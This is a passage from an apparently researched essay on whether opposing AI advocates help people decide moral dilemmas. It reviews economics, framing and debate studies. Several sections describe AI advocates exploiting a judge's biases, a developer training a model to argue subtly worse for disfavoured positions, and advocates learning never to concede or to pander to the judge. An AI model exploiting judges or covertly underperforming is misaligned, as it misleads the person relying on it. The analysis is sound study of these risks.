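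But the remaining push grows with skill. Suppose she has no prior leaning and the reasons favour A by 0.5. At a skill of 1, the log-odds of A are 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and A wins 57% of the time. At a skill of 5, they are 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, and A wins 38% of the time. The worse side now usually wins, even though the advocates are still equally skilled and the reasons have not changed.

This assumes that skill makes the advocates better only at exploiting her. More skilled advocates should also find better reasons, explain them more clearly and expose more of the other side's mistakes. If skill multiplies the force of reasons as well, the log-odds at a skill of 5 are 5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.5, and A wins 82% of the time. A third possibility is that reasons gain force more slowly than exploitation does, for example with the square root of skill:

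| Skill of both advocates | A wins if only exploitation grows | A wins if reasons grow more slowly | A wins if both grow equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 5 | 38% | 53% | 82% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 95% |

Most of the disagreement about whether opposing advocates are safe is about which column is closest to the truth. With these numbers, the side with the better reasons stays ahead only while exploitation has grown less than two and a half times as much as the force of reasons. In the middle column, that side is still slightly ahead at a skill of 5 but clearly behind at 10, so a procedure that works in tests on present systems could fail with more skilled ones.

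In the debates about hidden stories, better debaters made judges more accurate, as in the last column. However, those debaters could prove their quotations were real, so they could use their skill to present verified evidence. No experiment has measured the two growth rates on a question about how much loyalty should count.

Existing research on how AI systems persuade does not settle whether equally skilled advocates cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why persuaders who made more checkable claims changed people's views more, and each implies a different result in a debate. If people take a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case, two lists of equal length should cancel out. If every claim adds a little, the side with more to say will win. If a long list mainly raises the chance of including the one argument that a particular person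 finds irresistible, the outcome depends on which side that argument favours.

The second and third explanations are troubling because there is more to say for some moral positions than for others. An advocate for the care home can cite fall rates, nursing ratios and studies of exhausted carers. The other advocate's main point may be that the daughter gave her word, which takes one sentence to say. Even if a word limit makes the speeches equally long, the first advocate still has more evidence to cite.

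Equal skill is hard to arrange. Carro and colleagues found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed, so two copies of one model may be unequal when one has to argue for the side it rejects. Small differences in skill matter because each advocate's influence is large compared with the difference between the two influences. In the illustration, if A's advocate has a skill of 4 and B's has a skill of 5, the push towards B is 6 − 4 = 2 instead of 1. With the force of reasons fixed at 0.5, A's chance of winning falls from 38% to 18%.

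### What economists have proved about competing persuaders

Economists have studied competing persuaders since the 1980s, usually by asking what a rational decision maker would learn from them. Their results are more favourable to opposing advocates than the illustration is, because their studies largely assume there is no exploitation.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition brings out all the relevant information. They assumed that information is *verifiable*, meaning that someone can withhold a fact but can't fake one. Suppose an adviser who favours a care home wants to show the daughter its inspection report if it is good and keep quiet about it if it is bad. If she understands his motives and knows that the report exists, she can assume the worst whenever he does not produce it. He would then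 rather show her a mediocre report than have her imagine a terrible one. In this case, one biased adviser is enough to bring out the information without competition.

If the daughter doesn't know what information to expect or doesn't think about why someone might be silent, she can't protect herself in this way. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition alone does not generally protect such a person, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. When they are, one advocate will want to show her a bad report that the other wants to hide, so she will see it without having to be suspicious. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of the result, she learns everything if, whatever the facts are, at least one party wants them known. This is a strong argument for assigning advocates to opposite sides when the daughter is choosing a care home.

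Opposition can also make advocates search harder. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) considered a decision maker who hires people to gather costly information. She can't see how hard they work and can base their pay only on what she decides. If a single investigator finds strong evidence for both sides, her decision may be the same as if he had found nothing, so she can't reward him for the extra work. Two advocates avoid this problem because each earns a reward for moving the decision towards one side. Dewatripont and Tirole concluded that two opposed advocates are better than one unbiased investigator because they either produce more information or cost less.

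AI debaters resemble these employees in one important respect, because training rewards them according to the verdict. But searching takes an AI system little effort, so the difficulty of motivating an investigator may matter less than it does with people. The argument also addresses how much evidence the advocates gather, not whether the decision maker will weigh it well.

Gentzkow and Kamenica asked when competition could make things worse, and gave an example with two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can either reveal how well its own drug works for each patient or reveal nothing. The companies' shares of all patients are then as follows:

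| What the companies do | Share for company 1 | Share for company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reveals | 25% | 25% |
| Only company 1 reveals | 20% | 40% |
| Only company 2 reveals | 40% | 20% |
| Both reveal | 34% | 34% |

Both companies would sell more if both revealed the truth. But each does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, because revealing the truth drives away many patients who would otherwise have bought its drug. Competition therefore leaves patients with no information, while two companies working together would tell them everything.

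The problem disappears if each company can also test its rival's drug, since each then has a reason to expose the other's failures. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalised this into a condition called *Blackwell-connected*, after the statistician David Blackwell. It holds if, whatever the others reveal, each persuader could alone produce any more informative result that all of them could produce together. They proved that only under this condition is competition certain to reveal no less than cooperation, whatever the persuaders want. This guarantee is modest, because competition and cooperation may reveal different things that can't be ranked by how informative they are.

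In the daughter's case, both advocates should have access to the same material. If only the advocate for the care home could read the home's records, and only the other advocate could read the father's letters, each might leave out whatever hurt its own case. Two AI systems can easily read everything, so a debate between them can come closer to equal access than many human contests do.

The proof also assumes that persuaders reveal information simultaneously. Gentzkow and Kamenica warn that when persuaders take turns, all of them may stay silent for fear of what the first disclosure would provoke. This is less likely when two advocates have strictly opposed interests, because if full disclosure would hurt one, it would help the other, who could then disclose first.

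Several other assumptions fail once the daughter has the facts and has to decide how much her promise should count against her health. No advocate could produce a document showing that loyalty matters more, or that health does, so she learns nothing from an advocate's failure to produce one. It also isn't clear that there is any fact that one of the advocates wants her to know, and if there isn't, their opposed interests can't bring it out.

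The daughter also differs from the decision maker in these proofs. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no persuader can drown out the others with useless messages, which they interpret as describing a judge who processes everything without effort and draws the correct conclusion. The worst an advocate can do to such a judge is tell her nothing. The daughter might face dozens of claims from each side, and Hackenburg and colleagues worry that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to determine what matters most. The proofs describe a judge with no biases to exploit, so they can't show what happens when *X* in the illustration is not zero.

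A claim that no one can verify can still be useful. Gentzkow and Kamenica mention a result by the economist Marco Battaglini, who studied advisers who can lie without penalty and can't prove what they say. When there is more than one issue to settle, a decision maker with two such advisers can usually learn the whole truth by playing their interests off against each other. But this works only if both advisers know the truth, and they may have no more evidence than she does about how much moral weight a promise carries.

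### What people do after hearing both sides

Political scientists have tested how people respond to competing messages, mostly using *frames*, which present an issue in terms of one consideration rather than another. For instance, a hate group's rally can be presented as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Early experiments gave people only one frame and found large effects, which suggested that opinions were easy to sway.

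Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) questioned this in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, because citizens in a democracy usually hear both sides. In survey experiments with Americans, they gave some people one frame and others two opposing frames. A single frame pulled people towards its side, even against their own general principles. People who heard both frames were more likely to take the side that matched their principles. For example, people who cared most about free speech tended to support the right to hold the rally, while those who cared most about order tended to oppose it.

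This is good evidence that opposition can protect people from one-sided influence. It also shows that people may fall back on the values they brought with them. That would help a judge who knows what she values and risks losing sight of it. But the daughter values both loyalty and her own health, so returning to her principles would not settle which should prevail. If a judge's principles are mistaken, this kind of protection leaves them uncorrected.

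Sniderman and Theriault chose frames that were both reasonably strong. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, also varied the frames' strength. One of their experiments concerned a proposal to limit a city's growth. They first had other people rate how effective different frames were. The strong frame in favour of the proposal was protecting open space, and the weak one was building a sense of community. The strong frame against it was its economic cost, and the weak one was that ordinary voters lacked the competence to decide such matters.

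When two strong frames opposed each other, they largely cancelled out. When a strong frame met a weak one, opinion moved towards the strong side, even if people encountered the weak frame more than once. Sometimes the weak frame backfired and pushed people further from the position it supported. This is reassuring about advocates who try to win by repeating a poor argument, but making many different claims may still work better.

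In this research, a "strong" frame is one that people find effective, which can be because it appeals to a fear or prejudice. The experiments show that opposing frames cancel out only when they are equally persuasive. They do not show that the stronger frame has better reasons behind it. Skilled AI advocates would each look for the most effective frame available to their side, but one side may have a more effective frame available than the other.

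### Conflicting advice about moral dilemmas

Wolff's doctoral dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026), comes closer to the daughter's situation. In the third of its four studies, 361 German speakers considered four moral dilemmas. Two were *sacrificial*, meaning participants could choose to harm someone to save more people. The other two were everyday conflicts between a selfish and an altruistic option.

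For each dilemma, participants read two pieces of advice, each two or three sentences long with a brief justification. Wolff attributed one to an AI system and the other to a person, whose photograph appeared beside the advice. ChatGPT had written both, and Wolff assigned the labels at random, so neither supposed adviser had better arguments on average. The advisers sometimes agreed and sometimes recommended opposite options. Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 100.

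Agreement between the advisers had a large effect. In the sacrificial dilemmas, the odds of choosing to sacrifice someone were about 8.4 times as high when both advisers recommended it as when both opposed it. In the everyday dilemmas, the odds of a selfish choice were about 5.7 times as high. Each effect was around 25 points on the scale. These ratios are very uncertain, with plausible values from about 2 to 34 for the sacrificial dilemmas and 2 to 15 for the everyday ones. Many people also resisted the advice, since only 61% to 68% made the choice that both advisers recommended.

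When the advisers disagreed, neither had a consistent advantage:

| Dilemma | Followed the AI system | Followed the person | More common choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy (sacrificial) | 51.9% | 45.3% | Sacrifice, 66.3% |
| Submarine (sacrificial) | 46.6% | 43.5% | Sacrifice, 50.3% |
| Hamster (everyday) | 45.5% | 51.9% | Selfish, 72.0% |
| Neighbour (everyday) | 48.4% | 46.8% | Altruistic, 68.1% |

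The remaining participants chose the exact middle of the scale.

Wolff mainly tested whether people prefer a human adviser to an artificial one, and found that they did not. The study gives only indirect evidence on whether opposing advice cancels out, because every participant received advice and there was no comparison group to show what people choose without it.

Two comparisons nevertheless fit the cancellation argument. The first is between participants whose advisers agreed, on either option, and those whose advisers disagreed. In the economy dilemma, 67.0% of the first group and 66.3% of the second chose the sacrifice, and the differences in the submarine and neighbour dilemmas were similarly small. If Wolff's random assignment made agreeing advisers recommend each option about equally often, their influence would roughly average out, and cancellation predicts that conflicting advice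 would produce a similar split. In the hamster dilemma, selfish choices were about 11 percentage points more common after conflicting advice, but that difference could be due to chance.

The second comparison uses Wolff's earlier study of everyday dilemmas, in which people heard from only one adviser. From the odds reported there, selfish advice instead of altruistic advice from an AI system made a selfish choice about 2.2 times as likely, in terms of odds, and the same change in human advice made it about 2.4 times as likely. If two advisers' influences add up on the log-odds scale, as in the illustration, their odds should multiply:

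2.2 × 2.4 ≈ 5.3.

This is close to the 5.7 that Wolff found with two advisers who agreed. Influences that add when advisers agree should subtract when they disagree. The match may be partly luck, because the two studies used different dilemmas and the 5.7 is very uncertain.

None of this shows that people weighed the reasons. The share of selfish choices ranged from 72% in the hamster dilemma to 27% in the neighbour dilemma, even though participants heard a case for each side every time. They may have found better reasons on one side of each dilemma, or they may have ignored both advisers and done what they were already inclined to do. People tended to follow the adviser they rated as more helpful, but they gave these ratings after deciding, and Wolff warns that they may have called an adviser helpful because it had argued for what they chose.

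One result suggests that irrelevant details can sway people when advice is evenly balanced. In the sacrificial dilemmas, the odds of following the AI system were about half as high when the person in the photograph was of the participant's own sex. People were also less likely to follow the AI system if they felt similar to the human adviser. The sex of someone in a photograph has no bearing on whether to sacrifice a life, so this looks like a small case of exploitability. The evidence is weak, because the effect of sex did not appear clearly in the everyday dilemmas and Wolff tested many possible influences without correcting for their number. Two AI advocates with matching names and no faces would avoid the problem.

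Wolff's advisers also never replied to each other, so taking part in the study was closer to reading two short written cases than to watching a debate. The study can't show whether an opponent who exposes a manipulative appeal is more effective than one who only argues for the other side.

### Faults that both advocates share

Opposing advocates can cancel out only the faults that push in opposite directions. They also share some faults, which neither has an incentive, or even the ability, to point out.

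A second adviser is valuable partly because they have looked at the question independently. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite work by the economist Hyun Song Shin, which found that two opposed advocates, each with a separate piece of evidence, always produce more information than a decision maker gets from seeing one piece directly. Two copies of one model do not have separate evidence, because they learned from the same text and went through the same later training. If one wrongly believes that people with dementia soon forget where they used to live, the other probably does too. The daughter would hear the claim go unchallenged and might reasonably take that as a sign that it is true.

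The advocates may also omit the same consideration. Suppose one argues for the care home and the other for keeping the father with his daughter. Both argue well, but neither considers whether her brother could take him in for half of each year. Their disagreement makes the discussion look thorough, although it leaves out the best option.

An omission can also reverse the balance between two options that the advocates do discuss. In the illustration, the reasons favoured A by 0.5. If both advocates overlook a consideration worth 0.8 in favour of B, the full set of reasons favours B by 0.3, but the daughter still sees A ahead by 0.5. If the advocates became better at presenting the reasons they know about, she would become more confident in the wrong answer. In the version where skill strengthens reasons and exploitation equally, A would still win 82% of the time at a skill of 5.

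Shared moral assumptions are harder to notice than missing facts. Both advocates might treat the promise as one cost to weigh against others, because their training made that way of thinking natural to them. Neither would then represent a person who believes that a promise rules some options out altogether, even though one of them defends keeping it. Carro and colleagues tested four models from three developers, and all four favoured the law when it conflicted with a promise, so choosing advocates from different companies may not provide much variety.

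A developer could also create such a fault on purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. The more familiar one is that rich campaigns, companies and governments may get the best systems while their opponents get worse ones. Giving both sides the same system solves that problem. The other is that power may pass to the companies that supply the systems, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could happen even if all users had equal access.

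If the model refused to argue that the daughter may break her promise, she would know that she had heard only one side. But a developer could train its model to argue slightly less well for certain positions, perhaps by leaving out their best argument or conceding too much to the opponent. She would then read two fluent speeches and conclude that the position itself was weaker. This could also happen unintentionally if a company trained its model to be cautious about views that might embarrass the company. Because so many people use the same few models, the bias would be the same for all of them and would not average out across their debates.

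Using advocates from two developers would make it harder for one company to control both sides, and each model would be more likely to challenge false beliefs peculiar to the other. But the advocates would be less equal, and the cancellation argument depends on their equality. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems varied widely in accuracy, with some more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less. If a stronger model defended the promise and a weaker one defended the care home, the daughter might be responding to the difference between the models. She could run the debate again with the models on opposite sides. If the same position won both times, the difference between the models would be a less likely explanation, though a fault they shared could still have decided the result.

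## Choosing the positions and writing the best case for each

Whoever lists the positions can decide the outcome before the debate starts. If the daughter's list leaves out getting help from her brother, her advocates may never mention it.

### Who makes the list

An AI system can draw up a list of positions in seconds. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the term *Overton pluralism* for the goal of having a model present the whole spectrum of reasonable answers. (The Overton window is the range of views people can express in public without seeming extreme.) But the model may leave out answers that the people involved consider reasonable, so it seems better to ask them first.

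Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested groups of AI agents in which each agent speaks for one person. Each agent interviewed its person before the group discussion, so that the first opinions voiced in the group would not anchor everyone else's. In the same way, the daughter, her brother, the father's doctor and, on a good day, the father himself could each say separately what they think the options are.

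The organisers should also check the list against what outsiders think. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, a benchmark that extracts opinions from discussions among ordinary people, groups similar opinions and checks which of these groups an AI system's answer expresses. An organiser could check the list in the same way, using discussions among people who have cared for a parent with dementia.

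*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a system can look more pluralistic simply by producing more views, including unsupported ones. It therefore calls for validity as well as coverage. A view is valid if people actually hold it or regard it as defensible. Which views qualify then depends on who proposes them, who assesses them and how the assessors handle disagreement. Organisers have to make these choices, but they can tell the judge which positions they left out and why.

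### Four answers and two advocates

Suppose the daughter has four options: the care home, keeping her father with her, sharing his care with her brother, and a trial month in the care home before she decides. If she heard a good case for each, she would give the care home a 40% chance of being best and each of the others a 20% chance.

A two-sided debate can distort this in either direction. If the question is "Is the care home best?", the answer is probably no, by 60% to 40%, even though the care home is the strongest single option. Asking "The care home or your own home?" leaves out the other two options, so the care home's share rises to 40 / (40 + 20), or about 67%, and she becomes much more confident in it than she should be.

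The yes-or-no version also gives the advocate for "no" an unfair advantage, because it never has to defend any one alternative against all the objections. When the advocate for the care home says that the daughter can't lift her father, the opponent can reply that her brother could. When the advocate says that her brother works nights, the opponent can suggest a trial month. The original debate game prevented this by making each agent commit to an answer, and the same rule would help here.

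Giving every option its own advocate is fairer but takes longer. Four positions make six possible pairs to debate, and five make ten. If all four advocates speak in one discussion, the game is still zero-sum overall, but two of them can gain together by attacking the favourite.

Having one advocate per position doesn't give the positions equal influence either. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions in which AI agents, each representing a simulated person, divided a budget among four priorities in AI policy. They measured a person's influence by how similar the final budget was to the one that person wanted. If *p*ᵢ is the percentage the person wanted for priority *i*, and *g*ᵢ is what the group chose, the similarity is

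100 − ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ|.

Someone who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and got 25 for each would score 80. People had more influence when they told their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and agents that spoke later had more influence. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large had the least. Telling agents to argue logically or to use personal stories made no significant difference. An AI system wrote the final budget in every case, so human judges might respond differently.

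An earlier version of the experiment shows why advocates need definite positions. When the agents had to write a joint policy statement instead of a budget, they agreed as soon as they could, and the simulated people were easily satisfied. Four advocates who had to write joint advice for the daughter might likewise settle on advice to put her father's dignity first, which all four options could claim to do.

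Postponing the decision needs an advocate, but being undecided does not. The judge may still be undecided at the end, and she should always be free to say so. An advocate for indecision would have an easy job, since every successful attack on any position would support its case. Postponing is an action with risks, because the care home may give the place to someone else and the daughter's back may get worse. An advocate for postponement should therefore say how long to wait and what could be learned in that time. The trial month meets this condition because it would show whether her father settles in.

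**Adding a position during the debate.** We can't rely on the advocates to propose new options. An advocate who is trying to win has no reason to mention the brother if his offer would beat its own position, and it may even gain by proposing something useless. If the advocate for keeping the father at home gets a second, very similar care home onto the list, the 40% might split into 20% for each home, and the favourite would only tie with the rest. The judge, or an assistant with no side, should therefore add any new positions, and should treat two similar care homes as one option until she has chosen between a care home and the alternatives. A position added late also needs a full case and answers from all the existing advocates. Otherwise it may be at a disadvantage because it had less time, or at an advantage because it was heard last.

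### Equal time for a weak view

Suppose someone adds a fifth position, that a person with severe dementia no longer has interests that matter, so the daughter should do whatever is cheapest. Giving this view as much time as the others would create *false balance*, because she may conclude that thoughtful people are evenly divided about it. AI systems make this problem worse because they can write a fluent case for almost any position, even one they reject, so a weak position no longer looks weak.

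For factual claims, a fairly simple remedy is for the organiser to refuse to assign an advocate to any claim that the evidence rules out, such as that the father's dementia will cure itself. For a similar reason, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, limited their study of balanced AI answers to disputes about values. For example, they asked about support for carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing.

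Moral views are harder to exclude. We could ask whether a view has a defence that survives the most obvious objections, and tell the judge separately how widely people hold it. This seems better than giving each view time in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Stray and colleagues mention a version of the proportional approach, in which approval of an answer would be proportional to the size of each side instead of equal. But popularity is a poor guide to moral truth, and proportional time would have given the early opponents of slavery very little time to speak. Under the test of obvious objections, the advocate of the view about dementia would have to explain why a man who is frightened at night has no interest in being comforted. If the advocate can't do this in a preliminary exchange, the daughter loses little by not hearing the full case.

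### Testing a steelman

Once a position is on the list, someone has to write the best case for it and check that no stronger one is available. The check people most often suggest comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wanted critics to restate a view so well that its defender replies, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter test, the *ideological Turing test*, on the website Econlib (2011). A person passes by stating an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its supporters do. The name comes from Alan Turing's test, which a computer passes if a judge cannot tell it from a person. Caplan, a libertarian, was responding to the economist Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals can explain conservative views but not the other way round. Caplan offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal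 readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

The people who vote on a case should hold the position it defends. One commenter on the post suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals more easily than conservatives. To certify the case for keeping the daughter's promise, the organisers therefore need people who kept a similar promise and would do so again, rather than people who think she should choose the care home.

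Researchers could run the test on an AI system by showing each of these people two cases of equal length, one by the AI and one by a committed defender, and asking which came from the outsider. If 100 people each judge one pair, about 50 should be right if they are all guessing. Sixty or more would be right by luck only about 3% of the time, so that result would suggest that something in the AI's case identifies it as an outsider's.

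Passing shows that a case is typical, not that it is strong. "A promise is a promise" might pass easily because many defenders say exactly that, while a very good steelman might fail because it is better than anything they usually write. So defenders should also say which of the two cases they would choose to represent their position.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, measured how well people can argue for a side they oppose. They had 600 people in Britain write three reasons for their own side and three for the other side on veganism, Brexit or COVID-19 vaccines. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. A reason written by an opponent passed if supporters of the position agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons written by their own side. About 71% of these reasons passed on veganism, 64%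 on Brexit and 54% on vaccines.

When Brand and colleagues required non-vegans to agree outright with a reason, instead of comparing it with non-vegans' genuine reasons, only 32% of the reasons that vegans gave for not being vegan passed. But non-vegans rated even one another's reasons only 4.5 out of 7 on average. The comparison is important because a steelman can fail to impress supporters who don't agree on why they hold their view.

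The reasons were short, and the researchers had removed any insults before the raters saw them. *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports that American partisans could also write convincing 100-word statements while posing as members of the other party. An AI system that passes the test at this length has only matched what many ordinary people can do.

### How AI-written cases have done

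AI companies already aim for this standard. Anthropic has been training Claude to pass an ideological Turing test since early 2024, according to Harvey's news article *Anthropic* (2025). But Stray and colleagues point out that the companies' own tests of political neutrality don't ask people to evaluate the answers.

Their own study used 200 questions from Reddit posts about 20 divisive American issues, such as abortion and gun control, and collected 1,600 AI answers. Some were the models' ordinary answers. GPT-5.4 wrote the others, which were either one-sided answers for each side or "balanced" answers with a short paragraph for each. 7,434 people stated their own positions and rated answers without knowing which model had written them.

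Stray and colleagues choose the best answer by how much each of the two sides approves of it, *s*₁ and *s*₂. They discard any answer if another one does better with one side and no worse with the other. From the rest, they choose the one with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. Suppose one answer scores 0.85 with one side and 0.40 with the other, a second scores 0.70 and 0.68, and a third scores 0.50 with both. The third has no gap, but it is discarded because both sides prefer the second. The second is best because its gap is 0.02, while the first's is 0.45.

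The balanced answers met this standard more often than any other kind. Approval from the two sides differed by less than 5% on average, and people's approval of these answers was less than 10% below their approval of answers that took their own side. The ordinary answers of every model except Grok got more approval from liberals on average, so a developer who wants balance apparently has to ask the model for it.

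This is good evidence that AI systems can write short opposing cases that both sides find acceptable. It is not a steelman test, because participants rated whole answers and nobody compared the paragraphs with a defender's best work. Participants also rated whether each answer was fair, unbiased and inclusive of their view, but these ratings rose and fell together. Stray and colleagues think they all reflect general approval of the answer, so a high score for including someone's view may mean only that the person liked the answer.

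Another way to score an answer is to count how many groups feel represented. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 60-question benchmark that groups people by opinion and counts a group as covered if its average rating reaches a threshold. If three of the daughter's four positions have satisfied supporters, the score is 0.75. But on this benchmark, an answer that takes one stance often scores higher than one that presents several, so training a model on such a score could lead it to include fewer perspectives in each answer.

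### Assigned advocates and sincere ones

An advocate can defend a position because someone assigned it or because the advocate would have given that answer anyway. The Catholic Church used the first method from 1587, assigning a "devil's advocate" to argue against each candidate for sainthood. It ended the traditional role in 1983 and later invited Christopher Hitchens, who already thought badly of Mother Teresa, to argue against her.

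The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has compared the two methods in experiments. She describes the first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Groups of four considered how much compensation an injured person should get, communicating only by computer. Each participant favoured a low amount and saw messages that the researchers had written in advance. In some groups everyone agreed. In others, one member argued for a high amount, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the arguments were the same in both cases.

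Participants who faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own about the case and considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more thoughts supporting what they already believed.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether it helps to know what a devil's advocate really thinks. Groups discussed a management problem with a dissenter who followed a script. Some groups knew that the devil's advocate believed the position, some knew that the advocate rejected it, and some didn't know either way. None of these three conditions made a significant difference to the solutions people proposed afterward. Only a sincere dissenter, whom nobody had asked to play a role, led people to propose more and better solutions.

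Nemeth suggests that people don't engage fully with someone who is acting, because you can't change an actor's mind. Tomaino similarly found that people argued back less against an AI system than against a supposed human. If this explanation is right, the daughter may not engage fully with a debate between AI advocates, since she would know that both are playing roles. Telling her that one of them "really believes" its position might not help, as it didn't help the devil's advocates. Pretending that an assigned advocate is sincere would also be manipulative.

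Other research is somewhat more favorable to devil's advocates. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 managers and employees in groups of three. Real disagreement was more effective than a devil's advocate at preventing groups from seeking one-sided information. But *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option if their members disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. An assigned advocate may therefore work best alongside real disagreement.

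In all of these experiments, the dissenter belonged to a group that had to make a decision. The daughter is on her own and hasn't made up her mind, so she has less of a prior view to defend. The researchers also measured how people thought, searched or invested, not whether they made better moral judgements. Still, the findings are a reason to let her hear from real people. A man who kept his promise to his mother and a woman who broke hers could each write a page, or check an AI's case and sign it if they agreed.

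If developers also train advocates on the results, each arrangement encourages different behaviour:

| Arrangement | What training rewards | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned side, contest | Getting the judge to choose that side | The advocate never concedes, even when it should |
| Chosen side, contest | Choosing a side that can win, then winning | The advocate picks the side the judge already favours, or both pick the same side |
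| The answer the model gives when nobody has assigned a side, no contest | Stating and defending its own answer accurately | Positions that no model holds get no advocate |
| Written steelman, no contest | Acceptance by the position's defenders | The case flatters its defenders and hides its weak points |

Assigning positions to the advocates guarantees a case for each one, but it also changes how they argue. Carro and colleagues found that models attacked their opponents more when defending a side they had rejected than when defending their own view. The daughter could mistake that difference in tone for a difference in the strength of the cases.

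### Personas and the outcome of a debate

Developers often give an AI advocate a character as well as a position. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects moral arguments, using 131 relationship disputes that had divided human readers. The disputes came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four AI models rated each dispute from 1 (the poster is to blame) to 5 (the others are), while playing characters drawn from a set of 500 that varied in age, gender, country, social class, politics and personality.

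People's blame ratings averaged 3. Three of the four models gave the author higher blame ratings than that, whichever group their characters belonged to. Ratings varied most with the characters' politics and personality, with left-wing libertarians blaming the author least and right-wing authoritarians most.

Whether GPT-4o imagined itself as a party to the dispute mattered more than any of this. Its average rating was 2.72 as an outside observer, 3.30 as the author and 1.82 as the author's opponent. An advocate who speaks as the father may therefore argue quite differently from one who speaks about him.

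Characters who disagreed then debated for up to five rounds, rating the dispute again after each turn. Libertarians reached agreement more often than authoritarians. When a debate ended in agreement, characters who were less open, agreeable and extraverted were more likely to have kept their original answer. This fits the finding by Anthis and colleagues that less cooperative agents have more influence. In both cases, stubborn agents had more influence even though their reasons were no better. The models also became more confident during the debates, whether or not they had changed their answers.

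These debaters were trying to settle a question between themselves, with no judge to persuade, and the characters may partly reflect stereotypes the models had learned. But the results suggest that advocates for the daughter's options should all have the same character, or none. If a warm, flexible character defends sharing care with her brother and a rigid one defends the promise, the first may concede for reasons that have nothing to do with her father.

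Assigned positions can also weaken as a debate goes on. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which AI agents with different political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings as they argued. A written case avoids this problem because it doesn't change after its defenders have approved it.

### Which values AI cases appeal to

*Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated debates with human ones on 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions. An AI system estimated how much each argument appealed to each of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition, achievement and benevolence.

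The human debates included appeals to an average of 4.9 of the ten values, counting only values that made up at least 5% of a debate's appeals. The averages for the five AI systems were between 5.4 and 5.6, so AI debates do not seem to lack variety by this measure. But the most prominent values were often different. Only 57% to 67% of the top three values in the AI debates were also among the top three in the human debate on the same topic.

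The AI systems also spread their appeals more thinly within each speech. Li and colleagues measured this with entropy,

*H* = −Σ *P*(*v*) log *P*(*v*),

where *P*(*v*) is the share of a speech's appeals that go to value *v*. Entropy is zero if a speech appeals to only one value and rises to log *n* if it appeals equally to *n* values. The average was 1.25 for human speeches and between 1.47 and 1.55 for AI speeches. In a debate about whether love is a necessity, the human speakers concentrated on caring for others and on equality, while one AI system also brought in pleasure, achievement, security and several more.

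Li and colleagues then asked 120 university debaters to compare debates without knowing who had produced them. The debaters rated the values in GPT-5.4's debates as slightly clearer than those in the human debates (6.0 against 5.8 out of 7). But when asked which of two debates kept to a more focused set of values, they picked the human one 74% of the time.

Lack of focus could be a serious fault in a steelman, even though it doesn't necessarily make a speech worse. Someone who believes that the daughter must keep her promise because she gave her word may not recognise a case as their own if it also mentions her father's savings, family tradition and the comfort of familiar furniture. Defenders checking a case should be able to strike out even good reasons if they don't hold them.

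The study is limited because it used one human debate per topic and speakers trained for competition, who may focus more than most people do. The ten values are also too broad to show whether all the moral positions, such as the view that a promise rules out some options, are present.

### Written cases or a live debate

An AI that writes a steelman instead of debating live has no opponent to beat or verdict to win. If its developer hasn't trained it to persuade, it has no incentive to hide that the care home smells of disinfectant. The organisers can also check every text before the daughter sees it, as organisers of deliberative polls check their briefing papers. In a live debate, she may hear an advocate say something that no defender of its position would accept before the organisers can catch it.

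But written cases also give the other side no chance to reply. If the case for the care home includes the false claim that most residents settle within two weeks, nobody is there to object. The position's defenders are unlikely to catch the error, because the claim supports their side. The daughter would need someone from the other side to read the case.

On questions with known answers, judges got most of the benefit of debate from hearing a case for each side, though this may not hold for moral questions. Rebuttal probably helps judges most when a case contains a false statistic or a contradiction, and least when the cases differ only in how much weight they give to loyalty.

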